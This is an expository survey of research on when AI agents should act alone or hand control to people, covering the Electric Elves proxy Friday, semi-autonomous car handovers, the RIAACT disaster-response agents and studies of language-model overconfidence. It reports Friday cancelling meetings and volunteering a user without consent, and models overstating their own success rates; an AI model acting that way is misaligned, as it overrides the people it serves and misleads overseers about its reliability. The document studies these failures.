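Scerri and colleagues developed their model after their own office assistant failed in use. The assistant was part of Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Ten members of a research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Each had a software proxy called Friday, which ran around the clock and coordinated with the other users' proxies.

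Friday handled four kinds of decision: whether its user would be on time for a meeting, whether the user was willing to take on a role such as giving a talk, when to close the auction in which proxies bid for that role, and what to order for lunch. Decisions about meetings were the most frequent and the hardest. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) explains that Friday tracked its user through the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. It contacted the user through a window on the office computer, a handheld device or a mobile phone. But the user's location was only a hint of whether they intended to come. The user knew the answer but might not see Friday's question until colleagues had been sitting in the meeting room for some time.

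### Decision trees and a five-minute timeout

Friday's first version learned from its user's answers. A standard program, C4.5, built two decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests on features such as the meeting's time, location and number of attendees. One tree predicted what the user would want done, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes. The other predicted whether the user would want Friday to decide alone.

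*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports an early two-week test of the method on five users, with results for two of the more experienced ones. After ten meetings, one user's proxy stopped making errors, and that user let it make every decision. The other user handled each meeting differently, the proxy kept making errors, and the user never let it decide alone. The results cover 20 decisions for the first user and 10 for the second.

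Difficulties began when Friday had learned to ask and the user didn't reply. At first it waited indefinitely, and the other attendees wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday carried out the action its tree predicted. Once the system was running all day, every day, this led to four failures that they call dramatic:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
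- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he was unwilling to give, again after a timeout.

More training data might have prevented the wrong cancellations, but the 50 delays followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly. Each five-minute delay was what the user would have chosen at that moment. The tree could not represent everyone else's annoyance or compare ten small delays with one long one. It also treated a probable cancellation and a probable short delay alike, although a mistaken cancellation does far more harm than a mistaken short delay. The training examples came from asking users what they preferred, so they contained little about users who don't answer.

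### An MDP for each meeting

The replacement was a Markov decision process that Friday solved for each meeting. A state records who controls the decision, whether the user has responded, the time relative to the meeting, the original meeting time, the meeting's status and the user's location. Each meeting has 2,800 states, mainly because the model divides time finely. Friday can wait or hand the decision to the user by asking them. It can also delay the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce whether the user will attend.

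The transition probabilities cover two sources of uncertainty: whether the user will answer in the next interval, and whether the user will move, for example from the office to the meeting room. Friday's reward combines five terms:

- the value of a decision by the user, if the user answers;
- a penalty for rescheduling, which depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due;
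- a penalty for keeping the attendees waiting;
- the value of the meeting itself, which is higher if the user attends and zero if the meeting does not take place;
- a penalty for contacting the user, which is higher for a phone message than for a window on the office computer.

The rescheduling penalty becomes infinite at the fourth delay, so Friday cannot delay a meeting more than three times. The model also assumes that users' responses are correct, so if a user asks for 15 more minutes, Friday expects the user to arrive within that time.

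A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every state. In one resulting policy, described by Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks the user what to do if they have not arrived five minutes before the meeting. If the user is still absent at the start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. The user has ten minutes to answer, twice as long as under the old rule, and if they don't, Friday postpones the meeting instead of guessing whether to cancel it.

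### One meeting worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how these rewards determine whether Friday asks. A meeting is due to begin and the user is missing. There is a 60 percent chance that she will arrive within 15 minutes, and otherwise she won't come at all. The meeting is worth 10 without her and 16 with her. Postponing it by 15 minutes subtracts 3 from that value.

If Friday announces that she isn't coming, the others start without her, which is worth 10. Postponing the meeting is worth 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 10.6. If Friday asks her and she answers at once, it postpones only if she is coming, so asking is worth 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.8. If she hasn't answered after five minutes, Friday postpones the meeting, and the value is 9.6 because the others have lost 1 by waiting.

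Given the group's average response times, she answers within five minutes, as before, with probability 0.63 at her computer and 0.08 on a handheld. Suppose that asking her lowers utility by 0.1 on the computer and 0.5 on the handheld, and that any answer within five minutes counts as immediate.

| Friday's choice | User at her computer | User on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that she is absent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
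| Postpone by 15 minutes | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Ask, then postpone if she doesn't answer | 10.9 | 9.3 |

Friday should ask the user when she is at her desk and postpone the meeting without asking when she is out, so the MDP's state must include her location.

The narrow advantage of asking depends on her replies being correct. If she breaks one in five of her promises to come, while her overall chance of arriving stays at 60 percent, asking at the computer is worth 10.6, the same as postponing without asking. People often promise to arrive in 15 minutes and take 25, so Friday probably asked somewhat too readily because it assumed that every reply was correct.

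### Seven months of use

Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings between June and December 2000, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings that were cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself, and people made the rest.

Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for the same system. They report 1,128 meetings monitored and 285 rescheduled, 230 by Friday and 55 by people. Both papers describe a mix of automatic and human decisions, but the share of meetings moved is about a quarter in Chalupsky and colleagues' paper and about half for most users in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. Perhaps only one of them counts a meeting once for each attendee.

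These figures measure only how often Friday acted. As evidence that it acted well, Scerri and colleagues rely mainly on the fact that none of the four earlier failures recurred. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Group members also stopped emailing each other about being late, and they ordered lunch through their proxies so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers.

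The evidence from this deployment is limited. The designers were among the users, and three of the four failures had happened to two of them. They knew what the system was supposed to do and judged for themselves whether its mistakes were catastrophic. They ran no controlled comparison, and the papers don't report how many meetings the decision trees had handled before the four failures. Even 700 meetings in a row without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate of one catastrophe in about 230 meetings.

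The comparison also can't show which part of the new design accounts for the improvement. Scerri and colleagues credit the expected-utility calculation, which favors one long delay over many short ones, but the ban on a fourth delay was introduced at the same time and would by itself have prevented the 50 delays. A rule against cancelling a meeting or volunteering a user without an answer would have prevented the other three failures. Nobody tested the decision trees with these simple rules added, so the deployment shows that the MDP worked acceptably but not that the group needed one.

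In one case the researchers found that a simpler program was enough. Every week the proxies bid for the chance to present at the research meeting, and an auctioneer agent chose whether to close the auction or leave it to the human team leader. It closed six of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list, once with only four bids from nine people. The team leader settled the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a visitor. Since the harm from waiting and the pattern of bids hardly changed from week to week, Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code that left the decision to the team leader for a time and then took it back. They replayed three auctions from their logs. The MDP had closed them with 25, 14 and 29 percent of the time remaining, and the short program with 26, 20 and 23 percent. Both produced the same results.

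Friday also changed its users' behavior. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their proxy decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The MDP treats the chance that a user will arrive as a fact about the user, but here it depended partly on what Friday was likely to do. Users also felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their locations on a web page, and they worried about the credit card numbers it held for ordering lunch.

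### Did the policies match the model?

Scerri and colleagues compared the MDP's policies with the values their strategy equations give to simple plans. They did this for six situations in which the user stays in one place, because the equations can't represent a user who moves.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then take back | Ask, postpone, then take back | What the MDP did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
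| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, take back |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, take back |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, take back |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, take back |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, take back |
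| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, take back |

The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. Asking and waiting indefinitely had a value between −277 and about −2 × 10¹⁷, and the MDP never did it. Apart from its initial postponements, the MDP followed a plan with the highest value in every row, although acting alone was equally good in the fifth.

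In four of the six cases, the MDP postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone, which gave it time to learn more about the user's movements. The equations leave out this benefit, which is a large omission. The MDP and the equations otherwise agree, but this is limited evidence because both calculations rely on the same researchers' view of how users respond and how harmful delays are. The agreement shows that the MDP implements the theory fairly closely, but it is little evidence that the theory describes the office accurately.

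The earlier test used randomly generated groups of deciders, so its result does not depend on the office's settings. In 70 percent of those cases, the best plan transferred control more than once. In the office, the number of actions Friday took also varied widely from meeting to meeting.

### Why asking peaks at intermediate costs

Scerri and colleagues found that Friday asks more often as the penalty for mistakes rises, but only up to a point. They changed one weight in the reward at a time, solved the MDP again and counted the states in which the policy was to ask. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, that number first increased and then fell.

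In the meeting example, when the penalty for postponing is 1, Friday should postpone without asking, because an unnecessary postponement does little harm. When the penalty is 5, Friday should announce that the user is absent, because even a postponement that lets her attend gains only 1. If the user is at her computer, asking is best when the penalty is between about 1.9 and 4.8. Her answer is worth most at 3.6, where postponing and announcing her absence without asking are equally good. Similarly, in the checkout example, a check was worth most at the probability where acting and stopping were equally good.

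As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increases, Friday again asks more often and then less often. When the penalty is low, Friday decides alone because its mistakes about when the user will arrive do little harm. When the penalty is high, those mistakes are serious, but a question that goes unanswered is worse, so Friday again decides alone. An agent may therefore ask rarely because the decision is easy or because a delay would do too much harm. In the second case its decisions may be poor, and a supervisor who looks only at the number of questions can't tell the two cases apart. Friday also asks less often as the user's expected response time grows. The decline is abrupt because the user's decision is better than Friday's by a similar amount in many states, so a small increase in the expected delay outweighs that advantage in all of them at about the same time.

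These experiments also tested how much the hand-set weights matter. Small changes to the rescheduling and waiting penalties from the values in use left the policy almost unchanged. Changing the value of a meeting without the user altered the policy sharply at some values, although the chosen value of 0.25 was in a flat region. This is reassuring for the group's settings, but another office would have to repeat the check, preferably varying several weights together. The counts also give every state equal importance, however rarely a real meeting reaches it.

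### Rules the users set

Some users knew things about themselves that the weights didn't capture, and few could have expressed this knowledge as probabilities and rewards. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave them a tool for setting constraints. A user could forbid a state, such as a meeting at noon, or forbid an action in certain states. Some users knew they would always answer if they were in their office at the time of the meeting, so for that case they forbade every action except asking them. Users could also require Friday to reach a state or take an action.

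A forbidden state must have zero probability of occurring under the policy, and a required one must have probability 1. Friday therefore has to look ahead. Suppose a user says that Friday must ask her what to do five minutes before a meeting, and also forbids it to contact her while she is driving. If she is driving five minutes before the meeting, every action breaks a rule, so that state becomes forbidden as well. Ten minutes before the meeting, Friday then cannot wait if there is any chance that she will still be driving five minutes later. It has to postpone the meeting or announce her absence, even if she will very probably have parked by then, a result she may never have intended when she set the two rules.

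The algorithm works this out by giving each state three values instead of one: whether a forbidden event can follow from it, which requirements Friday is sure to meet from it, and the expected utility. It starts with the states that break a rule directly and repeatedly updates the others from the states that can follow them. When it compares actions, avoiding forbidden events comes first, meeting more requirements second and expected utility last, so no gain in utility can justify breaking a rule. *Proactive Service Agents* later argued for treating permission in the same way. If a forbidden and a required action conflict, Friday obeys the prohibition, and the system can detect the conflict from the calculated values and notify the user.

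Constraints also made the MDP faster to solve. Scerri and colleagues combined the rules of all their users into ten distinct constraints and applied them to a version with 2,760 states. The constraints eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the rest from about 3.3 to 2.5. Finding the best policy took 28 percent less time, and 53 percent less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. No single user was willing or able to supply ten constraints. Even with all ten, an enormous number of policies remained possible, so Friday still needed the rewards and probabilities to choose among them.

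## Handing over while the system keeps moving

Friday could postpone a meeting while it waited for its user, but a car on a motorway can't pause, and either the human or the automation must be able to drive it at every moment. In the wait-cost models of the earlier sections, an answer could come late or never, but control transferred instantly. A driver who has been reading must look up, understand the traffic, and get hands and feet into position, and the attempt can fail at any point. Meanwhile the car gets closer to the place where it can't drive itself.

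### Live states and dead ends

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to complete its task. Many such systems make plans that leave people out. A Roomba vacuum cleaner may not know that someone could carry it upstairs, so it can't plan to clean the upper floor. Other systems include human actions in their plans and account for the chance that the person responds late or makes a mistake. A Roomba like this could text its owner to ask to be moved, then wait.

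A state is a dead end if the system can no longer achieve its goal, even with human help. All other states are live. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers, keeping its battery charged and its radio link open. The rover is stuck, but its state is live. If the battery ran down and the rover could not recharge it, the state would be a dead end.

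Zilberstein calls a system strong if it plans with human actions and always maintains a safe state. The definition assumes that people respond eventually, and whether a system meets it depends on the model of how they behave. A rover that can survive a week of silence is strong if the model limits delays to a day, and weak if the model allows a month. He suggests making a system strong by having it override actions that lead to dead ends, including a person's mistakes, or by using idle actions that give the person more time. A car in a traffic lane has no idle action, so it can't rely on an eventual response until it has stopped somewhere.

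The planner should keep the system in a live state first and minimize costs second. Friday likewise put its users' constraints ahead of expected utility. Planning for every possible situation before the system starts moving is usually impossible, so Zilberstein proposes a partial plan that covers all the ways of staying safe but may not cover the whole route to the goal. He hypothesizes that a small plan can often do this, but the paper doesn't test it.

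### A route planner above a conversation with the driver

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turned this account into a model of a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. The model's upper level plans the route, and its lower level manages each handover.

At the upper level, a state consists of the car's position on a road map and who is in control, the human or the car. An action consists of a direction to take at the next intersection and the desired controller after that. The basic cost of a road is the time it takes to drive at the speed limit. If the desired controller is the current one, control doesn't change. Otherwise, the current controller still drives the next stretch, and a function ρ gives the probability of each party being in control at the end of it. The handover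 can therefore fail and leave the car in control at the edge of a road it can't drive, which is a dead-end state.

In this model, control changes hands only when the plan calls for it. The model does not account for drivers who take the wheel unprompted, the way the supervisors in Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment could take over their robot.

The lower level is a POMDP that produces ρ. Its hidden state includes the driver's condition, the time remaining and the last message sent. The car can send messages or abort, and noisy sensors give it clues about whether the driver is paying attention. The aim is to get the driver to take over without annoying them more than necessary. If the driver doesn't take control, the car aborts the handover and pulls over.

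A small example with invented numbers shows how the levels interact. The car has time for three messages before it must start pulling over. A chime gets an attentive driver to take over with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.3. A loud alarm works no better on an attentive driver but raises the distracted driver's probability to 0.6. From its camera, the car estimates a 75 percent chance that the driver is attentive. If a chime gets no response, that chance drops to 46 percent, because distracted drivers miss more chimes. If the annoyance of an alarm counts as one lost minute and a failed handover as 20, the best plan is a chime followed by two alarms.

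Suppose the quickest route takes 30 minutes but needs the driver for the last part, while the car can drive a 36-minute route alone. With an attentive driver, three chimes fail less than 1 percent of the time, so the quick route takes 30.2 minutes on average. With a distracted driver, they fail 34 percent of the time and the average rises to 36.9 minutes, so the car should choose the longer route. A chime and two alarms cut the distracted driver's failure rate to 11 percent, which makes the quick route better again, at about 33 minutes including the annoyance. The route planner needs only ρ from the lower level, so it can plan the whole journey without planning second-by-second messages.

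Wray and colleagues call a policy strong if it guarantees live states, and a system strong if its best policy is strong. In a longer version of the paper, they treat route planning as a stochastic shortest path problem, which means finding the route with the lowest expected cost when actions can have several outcomes. They show that the combined model guarantees live states, and they report that cooperation between car and driver was beneficial on OpenStreetMap road data from 10 cities. The road data test the route planning, but not whether drivers react to messages as the POMDP assumes. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the lower level, that the car can always abort a handover safely.

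An agent can also request a person's attention as a separate step before it transfers control. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, a robot's plan specifies both when to request its supervisor's attention and when to give up control.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured take-over time from the car's request, or from the event that required action, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The studies reported 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation describes variation between conditions,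 so it does not measure the spread among individual drivers.

Comparisons within the same study show what moves the average:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
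| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of traffic is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found that nearby vehicles delayed takeovers by about half a second, but a later review of 51 studies, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers.

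The first row of the table complicates any model with a fixed response-time distribution, because drivers who have more time use more of it, to check mirrors or adjust the seat. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for warnings of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers who take over slowly after a long warning may therefore be taking care. Fast takeovers can be poor, since several studies found abrupt braking or steering when drivers had little time. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel well before they are ready to drive. Zilberstein cites evidence that those who do not scan a curve some 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough.

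Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt. The averages exclude drivers who never reacted, so the reported mean reaction times are too low. Zhang and colleagues warn that rare extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause the accidents, and that their data can't establish a safe warning time.

### When to request a takeover

In 14 studies that reported both, drivers' mean takeover time was about 1.123 times the median, which indicates a long tail of slow responses. Suppose the logarithm of takeover time follows a bell curve, and takeover time itself has this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table compares this skewed curve with an ordinary bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation (1.39 seconds).

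| Share of drivers who take longer | Skewed curve (seconds) | Bell curve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The curves are nearly the same for ordinary drivers but differ by a factor of almost two for the slowest. The true tail could be longer or shorter than either curve's, since the ratio of mean to median is weak evidence about the slowest driver in 10,000.

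How much this matters depends on what happens when the driver is too late. Suppose each extra second of warning adds a loss of 1, because it takes the driver away from something else and makes the car ask about more situations that would have resolved themselves. If a late driver means a crash with a loss of 100,000, the car should ask earlier until another second of warning would lower the crash probability by less than 1 in 100,000. That gives 9 seconds of warning under the bell curve and 17.6 under the skewed curve. If the car gave 9 seconds of warning but drivers followed the skewed curve, it would crash about once in 315 handovers, and the expected total loss per handover would be 326, compared with 19.5 at 17.6 seconds.

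If the car can pull over when the driver is late, at a cost of 100, the best warning time is 6.3 seconds under the bell curve and 7.1 seconds under the skewed one. Using the wrong curve raises the expected cost only from 8.4 to 8.6, so the designers no longer need to know the tail accurately.

An earlier request also doesn't help with drivers who never respond. If one driver in 1,000 is asleep, the expected cost of every handover rises by 100 when failure means a crash, but by 0.1 when the car can make a safe stop instead.

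If pulling over also takes 10 seconds, the car must start 10 seconds before the end of the road it can drive, so it should ask the driver about 17 seconds before the end. At 30 meters per second, that is about half a kilometer. The car can get that much notice of a motorway exit from a map, but if its sensors detect an obstacle 200 meters ahead, it will reach the obstacle in less than 7 seconds. That is too little time for a handover, so the car must be able to brake or steer around the obstacle by itself.

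### When the agents disagree with the human

A handover can also go wrong after the person has responded. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) studies teams of software agents that work with a human commander under a deadline. In the paper's disaster simulator, DEFACTO, the commander and six fire-engine agents decide how to divide the engines among several burning buildings before the fires spread out of control. The commander sees the whole city but not what each engine sees on its street. In earlier simulations, human advice had sometimes made the team do worse, so always obeying it was no better a design than always ignoring it.

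RIAACT stands for Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time. A human decision is "inconsistent" if the agents believe it would substantially lower the team's reward. If they lack the information to object, it counts as consistent. An agent decision is inconsistent if the human disagrees with it. Whoever has control can decide or transfer control to the other side. After an inconsistent decision, the team can carry it out immediately or spend time resolving the disagreement in the hope of a better decision. A decision earns its reward only if the team carries it out before the deadline.

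In the paper's example, an agent decision is worth 6 if the human agrees with it and 5 if not. Resolving a disagreement takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Missing the deadline is worth 0, so trying to resolve the disagreement is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. The computed policy is to try when at least 14.8 seconds remain, and the chance with 14.8 seconds left is about 85 percent.

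The 2008 paper gives a reward of 6 for a consistent human decision and 7.5 for an inconsistent one. With those values the team would gain nothing by resolving a disagreement, but the paper's results show a gain. The 6 is probably a misprint, because a fuller 2009 paper by the same three researchers gives 10. With 10, the team needs a 75 percent chance of finishing in time, so it can start a discussion somewhat closer to the deadline.

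The policy also determines when the human should lose control. With more than 3.6 seconds left, a human who has control should decide. With less time than that, the agents should take over, because their decisions, though worse on average, take half a second instead of the human's three. At 3.6 seconds, the human has only about a 55 percent chance of deciding and getting the decision carried out in time.

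Schurr and colleagues treat time as continuous because the best action can change at a moment such as 3.6 seconds, which a plan with coarse time steps could miss. Fine steps multiply the number of states, as they did for Friday. RIAACT uses a time-dependent MDP with only a few states, such as "human has control" and "human decision inconsistent". Each action's duration has a probability distribution, and each state has a curve of expected reward against the time remaining. The best action changes where the curves for two actions cross. The team treats the resulting policy as a joint plan, so when one agent detects an inconsistency, all of them commit to resolving it together and don't start competing discussions.

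Schurr and colleagues tested the RIAACT policy in DEFACTO with a simulated human who had already made a decision that the agents disputed, with 8.7 seconds left before the deadline. They compared it with always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, for five distributions of the time needed to resolve the dispute, averaging over 50 runs. RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, and its advantage shrank as disputes took longer. The advantage was smallest, but still statistically significant (p = 0.016), when a dispute took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2. This result is puzzling because such a dispute would end within 8.7 seconds only about one time in twenty. The team should then carry out the human's decision, as the accepting rule does, and Schurr and colleagues don't explain the difference.

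The experiment also assumed that the agents' objections were right half the time, which is the hardest case for a fixed rule. If the objections were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, always rejecting or always accepting would do almost as well. The simulated human took equally long to settle a dispute whether or not the deadline was near, whereas drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data responded faster in urgent situations.

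The 2009 paper adds actions that the team can break off at any moment. Under the 2008 model, a team that starts a discussion and runs out of time loses everything, even though it had a usable decision when it started. If it can break off the discussion with just enough time left to carry out that decision, it risks almost nothing by talking until then.

### A safe state the agent can reach alone

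The breakable discussion and the car's stop at the roadside each give the agent an acceptable outcome that it can reach without further human action, provided it starts moving toward that outcome in time. The agent must therefore ask a person before it reaches the limit of its abilities, early enough to leave the time the person needs plus the time the fallback needs.

The fallback also has to exist where the agent will need it. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always pull over, but a long tunnel may have no shoulder. If the car can drive itself through a two-kilometer tunnel but not along the road just beyond it, asking the driver to take over inside the tunnel leaves it nowhere safe to stop. It has to ask before the entrance, more than a minute before it needs the driver, and stop there if the driver doesn't respond.

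Software agents can also reach points where it is unsafe to stop and wait for a human. The checkout agent can safely wait for a developer for as long as the old page stays live. But if the change also converts the shop's customer records to a new format, the agent may find halfway through that neither the old page nor the new one works. It should ask before starting the conversion, or keep the old records until she has approved the new ones, so that it doesn't need her decision when waiting would do the most harm.

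## Agents that misjudge their own competence

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the agent knows its chance of being right. Suppose the checkout agent estimates a 97 percent chance that a change is good, but only 90 percent of similar changes are. A perfect check costs 2, so the agent should ask whenever the true probability is below 95 percent. Using its estimate of 97 percent, it calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and asking 7.7, so it publishes the change. At the true probability of 90 percent, acting is worth 5 and asking 7, so the agent does worse by 2 on average than if it had asked.

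This mistake leads the agent to value a perfect check at 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 instead of 4, so it requests fewer of the checks that could expose the mistake.

Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in this example. An agent that puts the probability that a change is good at 0.90 when it is really 0.97 asks unnecessarily and loses 0.8. An unnecessary question never loses more than 2, the penalty for asking, but acting alone on a change that is only 60 percent likely to be good loses 14 compared with asking.

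DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a general version (Theorem 2). If an agent uses the correct threshold τ\* but its estimate is always the true probability plus a fixed bias μ, its expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. The proof treats the bias as a misplaced threshold, because the agent acts whenever the true probability is above τ\* − μ. With a bias of 0.07, the checkout agent acts on everything above 0.88. If true probabilities were spread evenly, the average loss would be 40 × μ²/2, so doubling the bias would quadruple the loss. If the checkout agent is underconfident, its cost stops rising once μ falls below −0.05, because it then asks about everything.

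A fixed bias is a strong assumption, and errors that cancel on average still cause losses. Suppose every change is 90 percent likely to be good, and the agent estimates 83 percent for half of them and 97 percent for the rest. Its average estimate is right, but it acts alone on the half it overestimates and loses 2 on each of those.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, bounds the loss for any pattern of errors in the agent's probabilities. If the agent uses the threshold at which acting and handing over have the same expected loss, its average loss is at most the loss from a wrong action times the average size of the error in its probabilities. For the checkout agent that limit is 40 × 0.07 = 2.8, compared with an actual loss of 2. Shaikh's agent hands over to a stronger language model, but the same argument applies to handing over to a person.

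He also simulated agents whose failing tasks sometimes look exactly like successful ones. As the share of such failures rose from 0 to 30 percent, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the handover rate fell from 47 to 37 percent even though the agent needed handovers more. The simulation follows the theory's own assumptions, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often real models behave this way.

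### The thresholds that models act on

An agent can misjudge its accuracy, or it can apply the wrong threshold to an accurate estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both errors in eight language models. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved an application or which of two films a user preferred. The researchers also told the model how often a simple statistical rule was right in such cases, for example 91 percent, before it chose whether to act or hand the decision to a human.

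All the models handed over less often when the hint promised higher accuracy, but at very different levels. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's handover rate and called the accuracy at which it crossed 50 percent the model's implicit threshold. Each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of asking, by the formula 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
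|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100 percent means that the fitted line stays above 50 percent even when the hinted accuracy is 100 percent. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini under the same instructions, its agent would go from treating an error as 11 times as costly as a question to treating it as about twice as costly. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

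The researchers estimated how accurate the models believed they were by removing the hint and finding which stated accuracy had produced the same handover rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments.

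This method infers confidence from behavior, so it counts a model as underconfident even if the model hands over a decision for some other reason, such as caution about a sensitive subject. The 201 is therefore less direct evidence than a comparison of stated probabilities with results.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the thresholds. They told models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking, which makes 75 percent the correct threshold, and counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and handing over:

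| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

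But the hint had supplied the probability. Without it, accuracy fell to about 84 percent, because the model made up a probability, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did correct arithmetic on it. Even 84 percent overstates the model's ability. When the penalty for an error is 50 times the penalty for asking a question, the threshold is 98 percent, so any made-up probability in that range leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the probability mattered, accuracy was between 48 and 68 percent. The training taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

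### Predicted and actual success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, and asked a second agent running on the same model to estimate the probability of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made estimates from the task description alone, from partly finished attempts, and from the finished repair. In a further condition, it was told to look for bugs before estimating.

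| Model | Actual success | Predicted before starting | Predicted from finished repair | Predicted after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In the most quoted result, Gemini predicted a 77 percent success rate from its finished repairs and achieved 22 percent. The harm from such a gap depends on the thresholds for asking and acting alone. With the checkout's gains and losses, an agent that states 77 percent would ask, which is right even if its true rate is 22 percent. At that true rate, an agent that states 99 percent would act alone, which has an expected value of −29, compared with 0.2 for asking.

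The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Estimates made before starting scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and estimates made from the finished repair scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. All three models scored lower when judging the finished repair, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences could be due to chance.

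Estimates made partway through an attempt were no better a guide to when to hand over to a person. Confidence fell during 71 percent of GPT's attempts and 97 percent of Claude's, by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. An agent that called a person whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted them during successful attempts as well as failed ones.

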